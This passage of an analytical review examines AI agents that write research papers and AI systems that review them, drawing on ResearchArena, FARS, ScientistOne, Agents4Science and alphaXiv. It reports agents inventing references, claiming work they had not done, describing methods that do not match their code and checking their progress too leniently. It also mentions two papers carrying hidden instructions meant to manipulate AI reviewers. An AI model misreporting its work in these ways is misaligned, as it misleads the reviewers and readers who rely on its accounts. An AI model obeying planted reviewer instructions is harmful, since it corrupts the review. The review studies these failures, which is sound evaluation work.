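Finding no publishable paper among 117 does not prove that the agents can never write one. Suppose each paper has the same probability *p* of reaching the standard, independently of the others. The chance that all 117 fall short is (1 − *p*)¹¹⁷. Setting this equal to 5% gives

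*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/117) ≈ 0.025.

A result of zero would have been quite unlikely if the true rate were above about 2.5%. That upper limit applies to the three agents pooled together. Each agent wrote only 39 papers, so the same calculation gives a higher limit of 7.4% for a single agent. Claude Code, for example, could have a success rate of 5% without contradicting the data.

At a rate of 2.5%, a batch of 100 papers would have a 92% chance of containing at least one good one. The batch would cost about $900, and someone would still have to find the good paper. The companies whose papers got through review may have had better systems than these agents, or they may have been better at picking which papers to submit.

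### FARS and its human reviewers

Human reviewers who had not built the test assessed a similar number of papers by the FARS system. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *FARS* that the system ran for 417 hours and wrote 166 papers on artificial intelligence. It started from nine suggested topics, could go beyond them, and worked without human help. Analemma made all the papers public, including the weak ones.

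The run cost about $186,000, or $1,120 per paper. Zhang and colleagues say the 102 papers they scored cost about $1,040 each, more than a hundred times as much as ResearchArena's papers. The FARS figure includes a large cluster of graphics processors, so differences in accounting may explain part of the gap. Despite the higher cost, FARS did not score higher than Claude Code.

Analemma recruited volunteers with reviewing experience, most of them PhD students, and 55 of them wrote 282 usable reviews of 140 papers. They used ICLR's scale, on which 6 is the threshold for acceptance. They could inspect the code and logs and had to check each paper's claims against them. The standard was generous in some respects, because reviewers were instructed not to mark papers down for being short and to treat a well-tested negative result as a real contribution.

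The average score per paper was 3.23, and no reviewer gave more than 6. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviews, only two (about 2%) reached the threshold. This estimate is fairly close to ResearchArena's upper limit, although the systems and assessors differed.

The reviewers rated the writing higher than the research. On a four-point scale, they gave presentation an average of 2.46, soundness 2.15 and contribution 2.00. They criticised the experiments in 93% of reviews, including every review that gave a 6. They also recorded an integrity problem in 39 of the 140 papers. Such problems appeared in 43.5% of reviews that gave a 0 and 2% of those that gave a 6.

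Mao (2026), in *How Is FARS, The Fully Automated Research System?*, examines one of the papers, which had attracted some excitement online for proposing a faster way to pass data between the parts of a large language model. Mao could not see where the speed came from and had Claude examine the code. According to that analysis, the whole gain came from defects in the implementation of the older method that slowed it down, and the new method silently lost some of the data. This is one blogger's reading of one paper, and an AI system did the code analysis, but it is a good example of a flaw that a polished manuscript can hide.

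The FARS reviews also allow a second check on the Stanford reviewer. Tang and colleagues had it score 165 of the papers, and its average was 5.00, compared with 3.23 from people. The averages for the human-written ICLR papers were much closer, at about 5.5 from people and 5.42 from the Stanford reviewer, with accepted and rejected papers weighted as before.

The Stanford reviewer thus seems to score human papers about right on average but AI-written ones far too high. Some of the difference must come from the procedure, since the FARS reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and were told to look for fabrication. But if even half of the difference reflects real overscoring, Claude Code's 5.45 would equal a human score of about 4.6, well below the average ICLR submission.

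### Invented references and misplaced numbers

How often AI systems invent things depends heavily on how they work. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, audited 75 papers by five automated research systems, including the researchers' own. Every system used the same underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and wrote three papers on each of the same five problems in computer systems, such as reducing the cost of moving data between cloud servers.

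| System | Invented references | Reported scores that reproduced | Methods that matched the code | Papers an AI reviewer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 3 of 196 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 42 of 201 | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 21 of 222 | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
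| ScientistOne | 0 of 337 | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

DeepScientist invented 20.9% of its references because it let the model write them from memory. The AI Scientist-v2, which first looked up each work in a database, invented none. Invented references therefore seem to be largely a solvable engineering problem.

Making the text match the work is harder. In AutoResearchClaw, the component that wrote the paper never received the final program's logic, so it made up plausible descriptions of the method. In four papers, The AI Scientist-v2 reported the score of a different version of its program from the one it submitted. In one of these, the submitted version scored 22.79, but the paper reported a better score, 25.39. The system's low figure for matching methods is less meaningful, because Meng and colleagues had to adapt the system heavily to tasks it was not built for.

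ScientistOne aims to prevent such errors by tying each claim to its evidence:

1. It retrieves papers from a scholarly database, reads up to 100 of them in full, and builds its bibliography from these.
2. After the experiments, it writes an outline in which every factual claim carries a tag that points to its source, such as a line in a log or a cited paper.
3. A program checks that each source exists and that the main numbers agree. A model then looks for contradictions and exaggerated claims, and the system rewrites or deletes whatever fails.
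4. It writes the paper from the corrected outline, checks every claim again, and removes those it cannot support.

Even with this method, one ScientistOne paper described a solver that used a language model to guide an evolutionary search, when the code was an ordinary routing procedure with no language model. Meng and colleagues also designed both the system and the audit, so ScientistOne was bound to do well on these checks. The tasks all came with a program that scored solutions automatically, which makes evidence much easier to trace than in open-ended research.

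Traceable claims do not make a paper important either. Tang and colleagues ran the Stanford reviewer on 20 ScientistOne papers, which averaged 4.00, a point below the FARS papers. The two sets of papers covered different subjects, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that reviews based only on the manuscript give little credit for claims that hold up.

ScientistOne's results also illustrate the selection effect. The AI reviewer in Meng and colleagues' audit accepted 40% of ScientistOne's papers. When Meng and colleagues kept only the best of the three papers on each problem, the reviewer accepted four out of five, close to the 78% expected from three independent attempts with a 40% chance each.

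AI can introduce errors when writing up sound research. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2026) tested the writing stage alone. Agents received a short summary of each of 51 published papers, along with the paper's tables, figures, references and, where available, code, and were asked to write the full text. Other models then counted the claims that contradicted the original. Claude Code made more than ten such errors per paper and Codex about three, although Claude Code's text was otherwise better. Codex was also more faithful than Claude Code in ResearchArena.

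Many of the wrong numbers in AI-written papers are real results reported in the wrong place. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced 256 numerical claims from 18 papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A program that only searches the files for a reported number would approve 87% to 95% of these misplaced numbers, so a useful check has to establish which run produced the number.

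### Do newer agents do better?

The 18 papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined came from a test of newer models than Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. For that test, described in *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and to list what a successful follow-up would have to achieve. One task was to find out how much hardware noise a certain quantum-computing method can tolerate. Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups, with no time limit.

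None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work it had not done. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents, including Claude Fable 5, never passed.

The zero is weaker evidence against AI-written papers than ResearchArena's zero, because the conditions were stricter than those of peer review. A paper failed if it missed a single item, and 128 of the 135 had inadequate supporting files, such as a dated plan, which few conferences would ask for. If a paper has to meet only 90% of the scientists' criteria for success, four papers by GPT-6 Astra pass, as do three each by Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But 83 papers missed the scientific targets themselves, which no journal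 would overlook.

GPT-6 Astra judged the papers and also wrote the best ones. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had another company's model judge a sample of 30, that model passed twice as many on integrity as GPT-6 Astra did, but it ranked the companies behind the agents in the same order. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the pass rates.

Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 attempts to see what went wrong. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned a set of experiments but left four out of the schedule. It then checked its progress against the schedule instead of the plan, and found that all 41 scheduled runs were complete.

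A smaller test was somewhat more favorable. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two recent AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, reviewed five papers by an autonomous agent. Gemini rated all five good enough for a workshop, while Muse Wonder was mostly undecided. Neither rated any of them clearly good enough for a main track. Both gave the papers high scores for correctness and much lower scores for novelty. This is limited evidence, but the agent's main problem seems to have been a lack of interesting results.

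Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found something similar with human experts. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, with six days and $3,000 for model use for each. The researchers who wrote those submissions then reviewed the resulting papers and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. They knew an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but their complaints were about basic matters, such as sweeping conclusions from a few small tests.

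Kirgis and colleagues found no significant fabrication. The agents handled the engineering without help, dropped attractive claims when the data contradicted them, and supplied code to reproduce every result. But they gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after testing them on small datasets, and left more than half the money unspent. When AI reviewers told them the research was weak, they mostly added caveats to the text instead of designing a better experiment. A repeat of one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

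## How far can reviewers' scores be trusted?

Most of the evidence on AI-written papers consists of scores from human or AI reviewers. Human decisions are noisy, and a second committee would reject about half of the papers that a leading conference accepts. AI reviewers are good at finding faults but worse at telling which papers are better, and they tend to score generously. A low score from an AI reviewer is therefore usually stronger evidence than a high one.

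### How often do two committees agree?

In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (Lawrence, 2024) gives the results for the 166 papers that both committees reviewed.

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 21 |
| First committee rejected | 22 | 101 |

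The two committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers, or 26%. The first committee accepted only half of the 44 papers that the second accepted. It also accepted 21 of the 122 papers that the second rejected, or 17%, so authors who keep resubmitting a rejected paper have a fair chance of having it accepted eventually.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, found that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and that about half of the list of accepted papers would change if the process were rerun.

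These experiments take a lot of work, because people have to review hundreds of papers twice. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, instead estimated the noise from 134,912 public reviews of ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025. Huang modelled each score as a mixture of the paper's quality and the reviewer's own leanings, estimated the size of each from how much reviewers of the same paper differed, and then simulated two new committees for every paper. Quality explained between 38% and 58% of the variation in scores, depending on the year, and the simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers. There was no clear trend over the nine years.

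Huang's method probably somewhat overstates how consistent reviewers are. It predicts 21.9% disagreement for NeurIPS 2021, but the actual rate was 26.6% among papers that both committees decided on. One reason is that reviewers see each other's scores during the discussion and move their own closer together, which the method counts as agreement about quality.

The acceptance of Zochi's paper at ACL was no fluke, but another committee could easily have rejected it. The two committees' average scores at NeurIPS 2021 had a correlation of 0.59. If ACL's reviewers are equally consistent, scores follow a bell curve and the conference accepts the top 20%, a paper right at the acceptance line would have about a one in three chance of being accepted by a second committee. Zochi's paper, in the top 8.2%, would have a chance of roughly 50% to 60%.

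Random noise matters much less for averages over many papers. In the average human score for the FARS papers, for example, lucky and unlucky reviewer assignments would mostly cancel out, but any bias that all the reviewers shared would remain.

### The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer

Human reviews are slow, so developers often use another model to score their systems' papers. The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer runs on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, and reviews only the manuscript. It writes five separate reviews of a paper under the NeurIPS guidelines, each with strengths, weaknesses, scores and a recommendation. The model then acts as area chair, using the five reviews to decide whether to accept the paper.

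Lu and colleagues compared their automated reviewer's decisions with the real ones at ICLR. They used balanced accuracy, which gives accepted and rejected papers equal weight, because ordinary accuracy can be misleading when most papers are rejected. In the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, for example, two committees made the same decision on 123 of 166 papers, or 74%. Rejecting every paper would have matched the second committee's decisions on 122, or 73%.

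Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the success rates on accepted and rejected papers. If the second committee's decisions are the standard, the first committee gets

½ × (22/44 + 101/122) = ½ × (50% + 83%) ≈ 66%,

while the program that rejects everything gets ½ × (0% + 100%) = 50%, the same as a coin flip.

The Automated Reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 69% on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, and 66% on papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in its training data. The drop could mean that the training data included some of the earlier decisions, but it is within the margin of error. Lu and colleagues compare these figures with 66% for human committees at NeurIPS 2021 and conclude that the Automated Reviewer performs about as well as people.

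However, the Automated Reviewer and the human committees make very different mistakes.

| Reviewer | Good papers accepted | Bad papers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 17% | 66% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 83% | 45% | 69% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 83% | 52% | 66% |

The Automated Reviewer rejects few good papers, but it accepts about half of the bad ones. "Good" and "bad" here mean only that the conference, or the other committee, accepted or rejected the paper.

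Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, of which 320 are good. At its 2025 rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 266 good papers and 354 bad ones, so only 43% of its acceptances would be right. A human committee would accept about 154 good papers and 116 bad ones, so 57% would be right. The Automated Reviewer's rejections would be more reliable than the committee's, since only 14% of the papers it rejected would be good, compared with 23% for the committee.

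Lu and colleagues also report that the Automated Reviewer beats people on the F1 score, which combines the share of good papers a reviewer accepts with the share of accepted papers that are good. This comparison is unfair because F1 tends to be higher when a higher proportion of the papers are good, and that proportion was higher in the ICLR samples used to test the Automated Reviewer than in the NeurIPS sample used for people. Random decisions get an F1 of 0.47 on the older ICLR papers, almost the same as the human committees' 0.49 at NeurIPS. Balanced accuracy doesn't have this problem, although Lu and colleagues acknowledge that any comparison between two conferences is inexact.

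The bigger uncertainty is whether the result carries over to AI-written papers. Lu and colleagues validated the Automated Reviewer on ICLR submissions, nearly all written by people. It may score AI-written papers too high, as the Stanford Agentic Reviewer seems to.

### Whose scores predict the decision?

Reviewers now submit many AI-generated reviews as their own, both at conferences and at journals such as *Organization Science*, which makes it possible to compare human and AI scores for the same papers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one human review and one AI review, as classified by an AI-text detector.

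In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher human score about 82% of the time and the higher AI score 71% of the time.

The real gap between people and AI may be smaller than 11 points. ICLR papers had about four reviews each, and only 21% of all reviews were fully AI-generated, so the human average usually combined more reviews and was less noisy than the AI average. The area chairs also saw these scores before they decided, and may have given less weight to reviews that looked AI-generated. Finally, a reviewer who secretly has a chatbot write the review is unlikely to have set it up carefully.

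Baumann and colleagues ran their own AI reviewers on 60 ICLR papers. Although they told the models to apply very high standards, GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 6.1, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers.

AI and human scores had a correlation of only 0.15, but the scores of two human reviewers of the same paper were about as weakly correlated, at 0.14 in this sample and 0.18 across the whole conference. One AI reviewer thus predicted a person's score about as well as another person did.

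The two AI models agreed with each other much more, with a correlation of 0.49. Shared habits are a more likely explanation than a better ability to recognise quality. If the models recognised quality better than individual people do, their scores should also predict the final decisions better, and the AI scores at the conference did not. If the models do share habits, adding more AI reviewers does little to improve the result, because they make many of the same mistakes. People's mistakes vary more and partly cancel out.

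AI reviewers' scores also depend on writing style. Baumann and colleagues found that automatically rewriting a paper, without any new research, raised its AI score by an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale. By comparison, the gap between accepted and rejected human papers in the Stanford reviewer's scores is only 0.25 points. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different AI reviewers. Still, a half-point difference between two automated research systems could easily be due to their prose, which is already the strongest part of many AI-written papers.

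A more elaborate set-up can do better. In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) gave the same model several reviewing personalities, such as a theorist and an experimentalist, and had another agent check their claims and combine their reviews. This panel matched ICLR's decision on 81.8% of 1,963 papers, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. When the personalities were used alone, the theorist matched 72% of decisions, while one told to be permissive matched 47%.

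Sahu and colleagues' sample was easier to judge than a real conference's submissions, though. ICLR had singled out two-thirds of the sample's accepted papers for talks or special mention, compared with about 16% of all papers it accepted that year. Half of the ordinary rejections were withdrawn papers, and withdrawal is often a sign of unfavourable reviews. Telling excellent papers from very weak ones is much easier than judging those near the acceptance threshold. The panel's result is evidence that AI reviewers can recognise large differences in quality, but it does not contradict Baumann and colleagues.

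### Are the criticisms any good?

A score can be wrong even if the criticisms behind it are right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) ignored the scores and had 45 scientists judge individual criticisms of papers in their own fields. The scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three AI reviewers, which could also read the supplementary files and any code.

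The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of the correct ones and, for those that mattered at least a little, judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The table shows how often a criticism was correct, and how often it got the best rating on all three questions. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Best rating on all three |
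|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer because its correct criticisms were more often important and well supported, although it was wrong more often. The other two models did not differ significantly from the best human reviewer. Newer models have since replaced all three.

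The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers had no limit. This seems more likely to have helped the AI reviewers than hurt them, since they could leave out trivial points, although Kim and colleagues consider it a stricter test for them. Over all the papers, the best human reviewers' criticisms received 544 top ratings, about twice GPT-5.2's 259, but they included more minor points. The AI reviewers also had to quote evidence for each point, which human reviewers rarely have to do.

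About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had made, and 82% of these were correct. But two AI reviewers made the same point in about 21% of comparisons between their criticisms, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. This overlap fits the high correlation between AI scores that Baumann and colleagues found.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial of AI reviewing, at the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review for the 2026 meeting received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to the human ones. The system examined the paper's story, presentation, evaluation, correctness and significance in turn, ran code to check some of the claims, and criticised its own draft. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under $1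 per paper.

In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage, 0.67 points on a five-point scale, was in spotting technical errors. The AI reviews were rated worse for overemphasising minor issues, making technical errors of their own and giving unhelpful advice. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

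The survey was voluntary, and only about 2,000 of the responses concerned AI reviews, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did, perhaps partly because the reviews contained no scores or recommendations and so could not directly get a paper rejected. Only 14% of committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

### Why a good critic can be a poor judge

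AI reviewers can earn praise for their criticisms and still give unreliable scores, because finding faults and ranking papers are different tasks. Every paper has faults, so to rank two papers a reviewer has to decide which faults are fatal and which the paper's strengths outweigh, and apply the same standard to both.

Suppose one paper tests a good idea on too few datasets, and another reports excellent results on test data that overlap with its training data. A reviewer might correctly criticise both and give each a 6. Both authors would receive useful advice, but the scores would not show that the second paper's results may be worthless.

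The AI reviewers' habits make this more likely. Claude asked some version of "How does the method handle this case?" in 22% of the reviews that Baumann and colleagues generated. That question is reasonable for almost any paper, so it does little to show which paper is better. Kim and colleagues and Biswas and colleagues both report that AI reviewers tend to inflate minor issues, which also makes it harder to separate serious problems from trivial ones.

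Kim and colleagues' study could not have detected poor ranking, because journals had published all 82 papers, leaving no rejected ones for comparison. The AAAI reviews contained no scores. Neither study therefore supports using an AI reviewer's score to measure the quality of an AI-written paper, but both support using AI reviewers to look for specific errors that a person can then check.

### Flawed papers in the humanities and social sciences

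Judging reviewers' criticisms also leaves out the faults they miss, which researchers can measure only if they already know where those faults are. In one experiment, experts made two damaged versions of each of 40 good Chinese papers in philosophy, sociology, education and psychology. One version contained a scientific flaw, such as an unsuitable method or an unsound argument, and the other contained a break in the logic. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Doubao-1.6 and 24 doctoral students then scored all the versions.

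The students gave the damaged papers clearly lower scores, but none of the three models did when given general instructions. In one case, the experts had replaced a paper's policy recommendations with ones unrelated to its findings, and all three models still praised the paper's logic. The models also failed to notice that the examples supporting two arguments in a sociology paper had been swapped.

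The models did only a little better when the researchers told them what to look for. GPT-4.1 went from finding none of the logical flaws to finding 15%, and DeepSeek from none to 30%. Doubao found slightly more flaws than before, but gave the illogical papers higher scores. The models were better at detecting faulty methods than unsound arguments, probably because a reviewer can check methods against explicit rules.

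These models are well behind current ones, and they had simple instructions and no tools, unlike the AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study. The experiment therefore can't show whether the humanities are harder for AI reviewers or these reviewers were just weak. A fair comparison would require planting similar flaws in papers from several disciplines and giving them to the same up-to-date reviewer. Without such a test, a high AI score for a philosophy paper is very weak evidence that its argument is coherent.

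## What have venues open to AI authors shown?

Because established conferences discourage openly AI-written papers, some researchers have founded venues that welcome or require them. Agents4Science, a conference that Stanford University hosted in 2025, received 315 manuscripts. In 2026, agents from 35 laboratories published 936 studies on the website alphaXiv. These venues provide broader evidence than the few papers that companies chose to submit elsewhere. The studies on alphaXiv were mostly careful but narrow, while more than half of the complete submissions to Agents4Science cited at least one work that a web search could not find. AI systems did much of the judging at both venues, so the favourable results are harder to trust than the unfavourable ones.

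### Agents4Science

Every paper at Agents4Science had to have an AI system as its lead author, though people could be co-authors. The organisers' *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* describes the event as a way to study openly how AI takes part in research.

The Agents4Science organisers desk-rejected 62 incomplete manuscripts. Three AI reviewers, running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the other 253 from 1 to 6 under the NeurIPS guidelines. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then weighed both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers, 19% of the complete submissions and 61% of those an expert read. Authors could not reply to the reviews or revise their papers.

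No human expert reviewed the other 174 complete papers, so the decisions don't show how many good ones the AI reviewers rejected. Also, not every team was trying to publish its best work. The developers of one automated system submitted a paper to get feedback from the AI reviewers, according to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025).

### Which fields did the papers come from?

The organisers report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that papers on AI and machine learning made up 64.3% of complete submissions and 69.6% of acceptances. Roughly one in five of these papers was accepted, compared with one in six from all other fields combined, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No other field had enough papers for a meaningful acceptance rate. The next largest were mathematics, with 15 submissions, and physics, with 10.

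The conference also limited which subjects it covered. It invited work from science, engineering and computation, but not the humanities. It excluded papers that relied substantially on laboratory experiments by people, so most of the research had to be possible on a computer.

One accepted paper, *Simulating Two-Sided Job Marketplaces with AI Agents*, was in economics. It used language models as the participants in a job market and reported that differences in the models' design affected the trade-off between efficient and fair outcomes. The human reviewer, an economics professor, called it "a really interesting paper in a fast-developing area" and thought the evidence supported the results. According to its human co-authors, AI did more than half of the work at every stage. The professor's approval is good evidence that such a paper can interest a specialist, but weaker evidence about AI-written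 economics in general, because a market of language models is also a computer science subject.

Another accepted paper, *Thermodynamic Guardrails*, is further from computer science. Researchers often simplify simulations of biochemical reactions to speed them up, but a simplified model can break the second law of thermodynamics, for instance by letting a reaction run "uphill" with no source of energy. The paper used a bond graph, a diagram of how energy flows between the parts of a system, to detect these violations.

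James Zou, one of the organisers, said in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) that a winner of the Nobel Prize in Economics also reviewed one of the conference's papers and called it "technically very well done". Reviewers did not usually fault the better papers on technical quality, and the organisers mention work that human reviewers considered correct but uncreative.

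### How much did people contribute?

Authors had to state how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the data, and writing. AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of the submissions, but in only 14.9% of the accepted papers. The organisers conclude that better papers tended to involve more human guidance.

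The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The percentages imply that about 12% of the almost entirely AI-made submissions were accepted, compared with 21% of the rest. With so few acceptances, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The gap almost disappears under a looser definition of autonomy, which requires AI to have done more than half of the work at every stage. Papers meeting that definition made up 56.7% of the submissions and 55.3% of the accepted papers.

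These figures also depend on the authors' own estimates, and authors at a conference for AI-led research had some reason to exaggerate the AI's share. Even the number of fully automated papers is uncertain. The organisers' percentage works out to about seven of the accepted papers, while the Denario team counted five.

People contributed more to the hypotheses and experimental design, which largely determine whether a paper has anything new to report, and left more of the analysis and writing to AI.

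### Common faults

The organisers built a program that searched the web for every cited work. It flagged at least one suspicious reference in 142 of the complete submissions and none in the other 111 (44%). Some of the flags may be false alarms, since a search can miss a real publication. Looking up each reference in a database would probably have prevented many of the actual errors.

Authors also complained that the models overstated results and wrote faulty code. Several found that the models produced few ideas, and one team wrote that its model "struggled to generate novel or complex experimental ideas" beyond the templates it had received.

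The AI reviewers found contradictions within papers. One manuscript named different genes in different places as the best predictor of how a disease would develop. Another gave the same statistic as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. A separate scan found two papers with instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the organisers accepted neither.

### How one reviewer can dominate an average

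The three AI reviewers received the same instructions but used the six-point scale very differently. The highest scores in the table come from *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* (2026), an outside analysis of the conference's public data. The last column covers only the 79 papers that a human expert also reviewed.

| AI reviewer | Average score | Highest score | Average distance from the human score |
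|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 4 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 5 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 6 | 2.73 |

Averaging these scores gives Gemini extra influence. Suppose GPT-5 gives paper A a 3 and paper B a 2, Claude gives them a 4 and a 3, and Gemini gives them a 3 and a 6. Two of the three reviewers score A higher, but B has the higher average, 3.67 against 3.33.

Gemini's generous scoring alone would not cause this, because adding two points to all of its scores would leave the ranking unchanged. A reviewer who uses the whole scale affects the ranking more than one who gives nearly every paper a 2 or a 3, because their scores vary more.

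A reviewer's generosity does matter when the threshold is fixed. A paper needed 12 points in total to reach a human expert. GPT-5 never gave more than 4 and Claude never gave more than 5, so a paper needed at least a 3 from Gemini. But a paper could reach the threshold with a 1 from GPT-5 if Claude gave it a 5 and Gemini gave it a 6.

The outside analysis overstated Gemini's influence when it concluded that the other two reviewers barely mattered. It based this on finding that ranking the papers by their average score was about 90% the same as ranking them by Gemini's score alone. But the reviewers' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.48. If every pair had that correlation and all three reviewers' scores varied equally, the average would have a correlation of 0.81 with each reviewer. If Gemini's scores varied twice as much as the others', the correlation would be 0.90 for Gemini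 and 0.74 for each of the others. Gemini would then have too much influence, but the other two would still affect the average.

The organisers could have avoided the problem by first putting the scores on a common scale, for example by replacing each score with the paper's rank among all the papers that reviewer scored. Without this step, the reviewer that agreed least with the human experts had the most influence over which papers they read. The table probably exaggerates Gemini's disagreement with the experts, though. Papers usually needed a high score from Gemini to reach an expert, so the 79 papers include many that it had overrated.

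### A conference with human papers for comparison

Agents4Science had no human-written papers to compare with the AI-led ones, but the first International Conference on AI Scientists (ICAIS), also in 2025, had both. Three AI reviewers assessed each ICAIS submission, and a human expert made the final decision. *AiraXiv* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the conference's submission platform, reports that the experts accepted 26 of 82 AI-generated papers (31.7%) and 16 of 32 human-written ones (50%).

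This is one of the few direct comparisons in which people made the final decisions, and the human-written papers did better. But the numbers are so small that a gap this large would appear by chance in roughly one such conference in ten. The AI-generated papers also had their own track, so the experts may have known which papers were AI-generated.

The AI reviewers gave AI-generated papers lower average scores than human-written ones, among both accepted and rejected papers. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that AI reviewers did not favour AI-generated writing. It is some evidence against such a bias, unless the experts were more lenient towards the AI track. In that case, AI-generated papers could have been weaker than human-written ones with the same decision, and the AI reviewers could have overrated them despite giving them lower scores.

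About a fifth of the submissions were revised during the conference, and the new versions generally received higher scores from AI reviewers. The research may have improved, but Baumann and colleagues found that rewriting alone can raise an AI reviewer's score.

### Nearly a thousand studies on alphaXiv

A larger experiment ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 on alphaXiv, a site where researchers discuss preprints (papers posted before peer review). The 35 participating laboratories, some with links to Stanford, MIT and ETH Zurich, ran 936 agents. Most of the agents led a single study from the literature review to publication.

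People chose the broad themes and the AI models, and set limits on computing power and spending. Within those limits, the agents picked hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, analysed the results and wrote the papers, which they published with their code and data. All the work was computational, and much of it was about language models, including how to train them further and how to interpret what happens inside them. The laboratories reported how much their own staff had intervened. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, a Vietnamese news report, notes that nobody had fully verified these accounts.

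The agents created 229 chat rooms, open to one another, and exchanged about 9,500 messages. They criticised experimental plans, shared programs and repeated calculations after objections. According to Times Higher Education, they routinely corrected preliminary claims before publication. One agent withdrew its main result in a message that began "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE". The agents acknowledged negative findings as often as positive ones, which would be unusual in papers written by humans.

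These good habits did not make the work reliable. The experiment's researchers found that interaction among agents was not enough to ensure rigour. When agents assessed only the text of a manuscript, they often missed mistakes in the code. Agents also often overstated null findings, presumably by treating a failure to detect an effect as proof that there was none.

### What rerunning the code found

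In the last week, one laboratory launched the Journal of Agent Research, with AI agents as authors, editors and reviewers. Its reviewers read each manuscript, inspected the code and reran the experiments on the original data. These checks caught flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text. The editor kept a public log of its mistakes.

The wider experiment offers similar evidence. Soha reports that when someone tested important criticisms by running the code and checking the data, the main conclusion changed in 77 of 156 cases. The report does not connect these cases to the journal, and it is unclear whether the conclusions that changed were the papers' or the critics'. The figure could therefore mean that about half of the seriously challenged papers had a main conclusion that did not hold up, or that about half of the serious criticisms were wrong. Either way, a reader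 who had only the paper and the criticism could not have known which was right.

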